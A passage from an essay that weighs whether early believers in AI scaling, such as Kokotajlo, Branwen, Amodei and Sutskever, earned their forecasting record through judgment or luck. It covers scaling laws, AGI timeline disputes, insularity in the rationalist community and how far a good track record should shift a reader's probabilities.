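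Early dates for AGI make up the third group. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei had been too bullish about AGI arriving by now, as had a few other people he knew of at OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks critics make too much of this, because many more people dismissed AGI as science fiction for years and now expect it in the 2030s. He may be right that more people made the opposite mistake, but that doesn't excuse this one. People who expected AGI by 2025 and people who expected it in 2100 can both be badly wrong, but only the first group had unusual access to the technology.

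### Reasons, other questions and public data

If the believers had more than luck, they should have stated good reasons beforehand. Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan's team did so by publishing curves that showed how loss falls with scale. Before that, the main argument for scale was that predicting text very well requires understanding what it describes. A model that predicts ice cream will melt in a freezer will have a slightly higher loss than one that predicts it will stay frozen, so training should eventually favour the second.

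Branwen sets out this argument at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, then admits that it had never convinced him. He was highly skeptical of the theory when he first became interested in AI. Scaling might have required more text than exists, networks far too large to build, or a different design for abstract thought. These are good objections, and anyone who raised them in 2019 was in the position of Branwen's Greek astronomers. The objections were harder to defend after January 2020, when readers could check the reasoning against measurements.

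The believers' record is mixed on questions other than size. Kokotajlo got the order of several technical steps right, which he could not have done by simply extrapolating size. The same circle made poor predictions about chip factories, propaganda and how rival companies would react to GPT-3. People who strongly believed in rapid progress had no advantage in the AI Digest contest either. The believers' advantage seems limited to predicting the next steps for language models, and perhaps to a few people.

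Private results explain little of the believers' advantage, because Finnveden and Kokotajlo worked from public papers. This is the best evidence in the believers' favour, but it also means that anyone could have made similar forecasts. Jacob Steinhardt largely did so after a year of poor forecasts on the MATH benchmark.

### Whose edge it was

Aschenbrenner's few hundred people may amount to only a handful of separate judgments, because many of them read the same essays and talked to one another. One participant in the 2020 LessWrong discussion found that their diary first mentioned worry about AI on 3 June 2020, with a link to Branwen's newsletter. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from April 2025, describes people with short timelines as an insular group who tell each other "increasingly small numbers" and reinforce each other's ideas.

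That description is overstated for the years before GPT-4. Yudkowsky, Christiano, nost and Barnett all belonged to the network, and each publicly doubted some part of what the believers expected. The post's forecasting evidence has also held up poorly, since it relied on low ARC-AGI-2 scores that models far exceeded within a year. Still, the disagreement inside the rationalist community is a reason not to credit the whole community for the few members who were right.

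Outsiders also made good predictions. Alexander wrote in Asterisk that the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 had been remarkably accurate about what AI would do by 2023, including writing high-school history essays. He found that AI had reached all but one of the milestones they were 90% sure it would reach, the exception being the video game Angry Birds. He was much less impressed by the 2022 survey, so ordinary researchers did not keep their advantage either.

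Employees had a different edge, access to private models, which let them forecast GPT-4's loss and some of its coding scores. Even so, Amodei expected AGI too early, and OpenAI's staff did not foresee ChatGPT's popularity. Apart from employees, only a few people made good public forecasts, so it is hard to separate judgment from luck.

### Whether it carries over to AGI

Kokotajlo doesn't claim that his earlier success fully carries over to *AI 2027*. He told Collier that it goes beyond the steps in his 2021 scenario by adding large organisations of agents, models that keep learning while in use, new network designs and AI that speeds up its own research. In his reply to Thane, he said it would be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 scenario did in 2025, because it involves predicting many more unknowns.

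How much a good record should persuade a reader also depends on how likely the event seemed beforehand. Kokotajlo told Collier that economists are wrong to dismiss growth above 10% a year as far-fetched, because growth has sped up over the centuries. He said economists who reasoned that way two hundred years ago would not have believed what has happened since. Collier replied that people at almost any moment in history would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution, and Kokotajlo granted the point.

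Suppose a forecaster says yes to 90% of the events that will happen and to 10% of those that won't. A yes from this forecaster should raise a reader's probability of AGI by some date from 2% to about 16%, or from 20% to about 69%. Collier and Kokotajlo could agree completely about his record and still disagree this much about what comes next.

Sutskever and Amodei, who were both right about GPT-3, now also disagree about scaling. Sutskever was one of the first to believe in scale, but Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* reports that by 2025 he thought the "age of scaling" was over and that research would matter more. Amodei said in 2026 that he still held the hypothesis he had written down in 2017. Their record on GPT-3 therefore doesn't help a reader decide which of them to believe.
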